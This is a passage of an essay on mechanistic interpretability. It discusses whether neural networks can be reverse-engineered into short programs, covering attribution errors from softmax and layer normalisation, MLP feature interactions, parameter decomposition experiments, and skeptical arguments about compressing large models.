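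Softmax also causes errors in attribution graphs. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets 99.995% of the attention, and a small change in its score has almost no effect. The gradient is therefore close to zero, which makes the feature behind this score look unimportant. But removing the feature would reduce the score to 0 and the token's share of attention to 50%. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of the gradient method they used.

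Layer normalisation lets unrelated features change each other's size. For example, a four-entry vector might contain two features, with directions (1,-1,0,0) and (0,0,1,-1). If only the first feature is active, the vector is (1,-1,0,0) and its standard deviation is 0.71, so normalisation turns the first entry into 1.41. If the second feature is also active and three times as strong, the vector is (1,-1,3,-3), the standard deviation is 2.24, and the first entry becomes 0.45. The first feature is as active as before, but later layers receive less than a third of its signal.

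D-RASP avoids this by replacing the division with a constant, which is a good approximation only for some networks.

MLPs are the hardest of the three, because a neuron can respond to a combination of features. In the example at the start of this section, `p` has no effect on `n1` if `q` is 0, and adds 1 if `q` is 1. Huang and colleagues try to simplify MLPs by replacing a function of many variables with a sum of functions of one variable each. This can't work for `n1`. Suppose that `n1 = f(p) + g(q)`. Then:

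```
f(0) + g(0) = 0
f(1) + g(0) = 0
f(0) + g(1) = 0
```

The first two lines give `f(1) = f(0)`, and the first and third give `g(1) = g(0)`. So `f(1) + g(1)` is also 0, but `n1` is 1 when both features are active.

In the worst case, a neuron that reads 20 such features needs a table of about a million cases. Trained networks may be simpler. In a preliminary study of how the parts of their model interact at MLP neurons, Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of simpler interactions, but they call this far from definitive evidence.

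Machine code can also depend on context. Whether `jb` jumps depends on whatever set the carry flag, but only through that one bit, which the manual identifies. A learned component needs a rule with a similarly short list of inputs, and whether one exists depends on which variables researchers choose.

### The case for finding the variables first

Olah argues that choosing the variables is the central task. A statement such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. A program whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables would be far harder to understand than even one written as a single giant function. Once the features at both ends of a connection are interpretable, its weight is too, because it measures how much one feature contributes to the other.

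Olah also gives a reason why the search may be feasible. Processors operate on bytes, which encourages programmers to give each byte a single meaning. Similarly, an activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons during training. But features often don't align with neurons, as polysemantic neurons show. When they don't, a single weight no longer connects two features, so it no longer has a simple interpretation.

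Olah acknowledges that `x` and `y` ultimately get their meaning from how the rest of the program uses them. This complicates the argument, because researchers need to study the operations to work out what the variables are, so they can't finish finding the variables first.

### Finding parts by what they do

Parameter decomposition turns this circularity into a method. It searches the weights directly for parts that have a distinct effect, and doesn't start from a list of features. A part is usually a very simple matrix, and a weight matrix `W` is the sum of many of them:

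```
W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ
```

Each part takes the dot product `V_c · x` with an input vector `x` and adds that multiple of `U_c` to the output. If `V_c` is (1,1) and `U_c` is (2,0), the vector (3,-1) has a dot product of 2, and the part adds (4,0). Identifying such a part therefore also gives its linear rule.

The difficulty is that there are infinitely many ways to split a matrix. For example:

```
(1 0)   (1 0)   (0 0)   (0.5 0.5)   ( 0.5 -0.5)
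(0 1) = (0 0) + (0 1) = (0.5 0.5) + (-0.5  0.5)
```

If the network only processes multiples of the vectors (1,0) and (0,1), the first split is better because it needs only one part for each vector, while the second needs both. If the network only processes multiples of (1,1) and (1,-1), the second split is better for the same reason. The weights are the same in both cases, so the parts of a network depend on the data it processes, whereas `add` is the same instruction in every program.

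Braun and colleagues try to split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with as few parts as possible needed for any one input and each part as simple as possible. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single part, spread over many neurons and layers. They would identify this part by its effects. Changing it would alter the output on texts that require the fact, and removing it would make no difference to any other text.

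The method recovered the mechanisms of all three toy networks it was tested on, up to a small error. These mechanisms were known in advance, and one of the networks computes more functions than it has neurons.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied an improved version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. For every part and every token, a second network estimates an importance `g` between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each part by a number `m`:

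```
m = g + (1 - g) r
```

An important part, with `g = 1`, stays unchanged. An unimportant part, with `g = 0`, is multiplied by `r`, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Training searches for the values of `r` that damage the output most, and adjusts the parts until the damage is small.

This strictness rules out a collection of parts that is only a list of answers. Such a collection could have a separate part for every text in the training data, built to reproduce the network's output on that text and marked as unimportant on all others. It would pass a test that removed all the unimportant parts at once. It fails when the test can leave some of them in place, because they interfere with the output.

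The resulting parts were often interpretable. One part of a query matrix is active on some linking verbs such as "is", and together with a part of the key matrix it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Parts of attention layers typically spanned several heads. Editing the output vector of a single part also changed the model's predictions of emoticons, which suggests that the rule inferred for that part was approximately right.

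The test is not yet strict enough. After 20 steps of searching for damaging values, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original's (0 means identical). After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts still change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that calling these parts the network's true mechanisms assumes that this kind of network has true mechanisms.

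Parameter decomposition is good evidence against treating names and rules as separate discoveries. English labels are added only after the method has found what each part reads and writes. The rules still missing are those for how the parts combine at neurons and in softmax.

### Explanation as a search for a program

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, told Filan (2023) that reverse engineering a network involves forming a hypothesis about what it computes and testing it, and that he considers testing the easier part. Forming a hypothesis amounts to writing a program. Doing this from inputs and outputs is program synthesis, which is known to scale poorly, while working from the network's structure is closer to translating between programming languages. Casper concludes that researchers need to automate hypothesis formation, and that explaining simple algorithms by hand is poor preparation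 for explaining large models.

Synthesis from behaviour alone is hard, even for someone who knows the variables, because the number of possible rules grows so quickly with the number of features. There are 256 rules that turn three yes-or-no features into one, and more than four billion for five. The weights fix the rule, so translating a transformer into D-RASP is mechanical and needs no such search. Researchers have to search again when they shorten the translation.

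Writing candidate programs has become much easier since 2023. But the programs that Claude wrote for attention heads usually described those heads poorly, so good candidates are still not easy to find. Casper's argument doesn't support either side of the dispute, because a candidate program consists of variables and rules, and the search has to find both.

### The possibility that no short program exists

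Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the whole project. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and people can only work with vastly shorter explanations. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller and more efficient model could probably have done the same job. Compression would also lose rare cases, where many of the risks are.

The size of a network is weaker evidence than this suggests. The four-layer model whose translation has 16 million lines performed a task that a three-line program can do. A trained network can be much larger than its task requires, and Huang and colleagues mention that networks may be oversized because this makes them easier to train. But that task was designed to have a short solution, and nobody has shown anything similar for a task such as writing ordinary prose.

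The point about rare cases is stronger, because a program that matches the network on 90% of inputs may have lost the behaviour a safety researcher is looking for. The essay also describes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task, and the group worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

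But a paragraph is an unreasonably strict limit. Engineers maintain operating systems that nobody expects to explain in a paragraph, because each engineer only has to understand the part they are working on. Parameter decomposition similarly tries to use few parts for any one input, however many the network has in total. Such explanations would add up to an account of the whole model only if the parts don't interfere with each other, and the damaging combinations that Bushnaq and colleagues found put that in doubt.

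Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to a general version of the objection, that faithful explanations become useless as systems grow more complex. Potts argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than the organisms biologists study. This is a good reason to think researchers can run any experiment they like on a network. It doesn't show that the resulting explanations will be short, and biologists often settle for explanations with many exceptions.

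### Operators, learned components and features

Neither gap is deep for a network's operators, because the model's code lists them and their mathematics is standard. The incomplete documentation of ONNX and the effects of rounding are problems for verifiers, but they aren't what keeps people from understanding a network.

The architecture lists every attention head and neuron, so identifying them is not the difficulty either, and the weights give each one an exact rule. The argument about semantics still applies in a weaker form, because these rules take a whole vector, or the vectors at every position, as input, and nobody has a general method for turning them into short rules over a few named variables. Some parts span several heads, which also suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit to write a rule for.

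For features, the unknown primitives are the larger problem. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, so they can't tell when a list of features is complete. If they had the right directions and names, they could use the weights to calculate the rules for how the features interact. But they judge a direction largely by whether those rules are short and hold across many inputs, so in practice they have to find the features and the rules together.

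Researchers also haven't settled how strict this standard should be. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of a decomposition that seems intuitively correct but would be rejected if it had to survive every possible combination of changes. They suggest requiring a decomposition to survive only the changes that researchers are likely to make, on the inputs they care about. The right set of parts would then depend partly on what somebody wants to do with the network.
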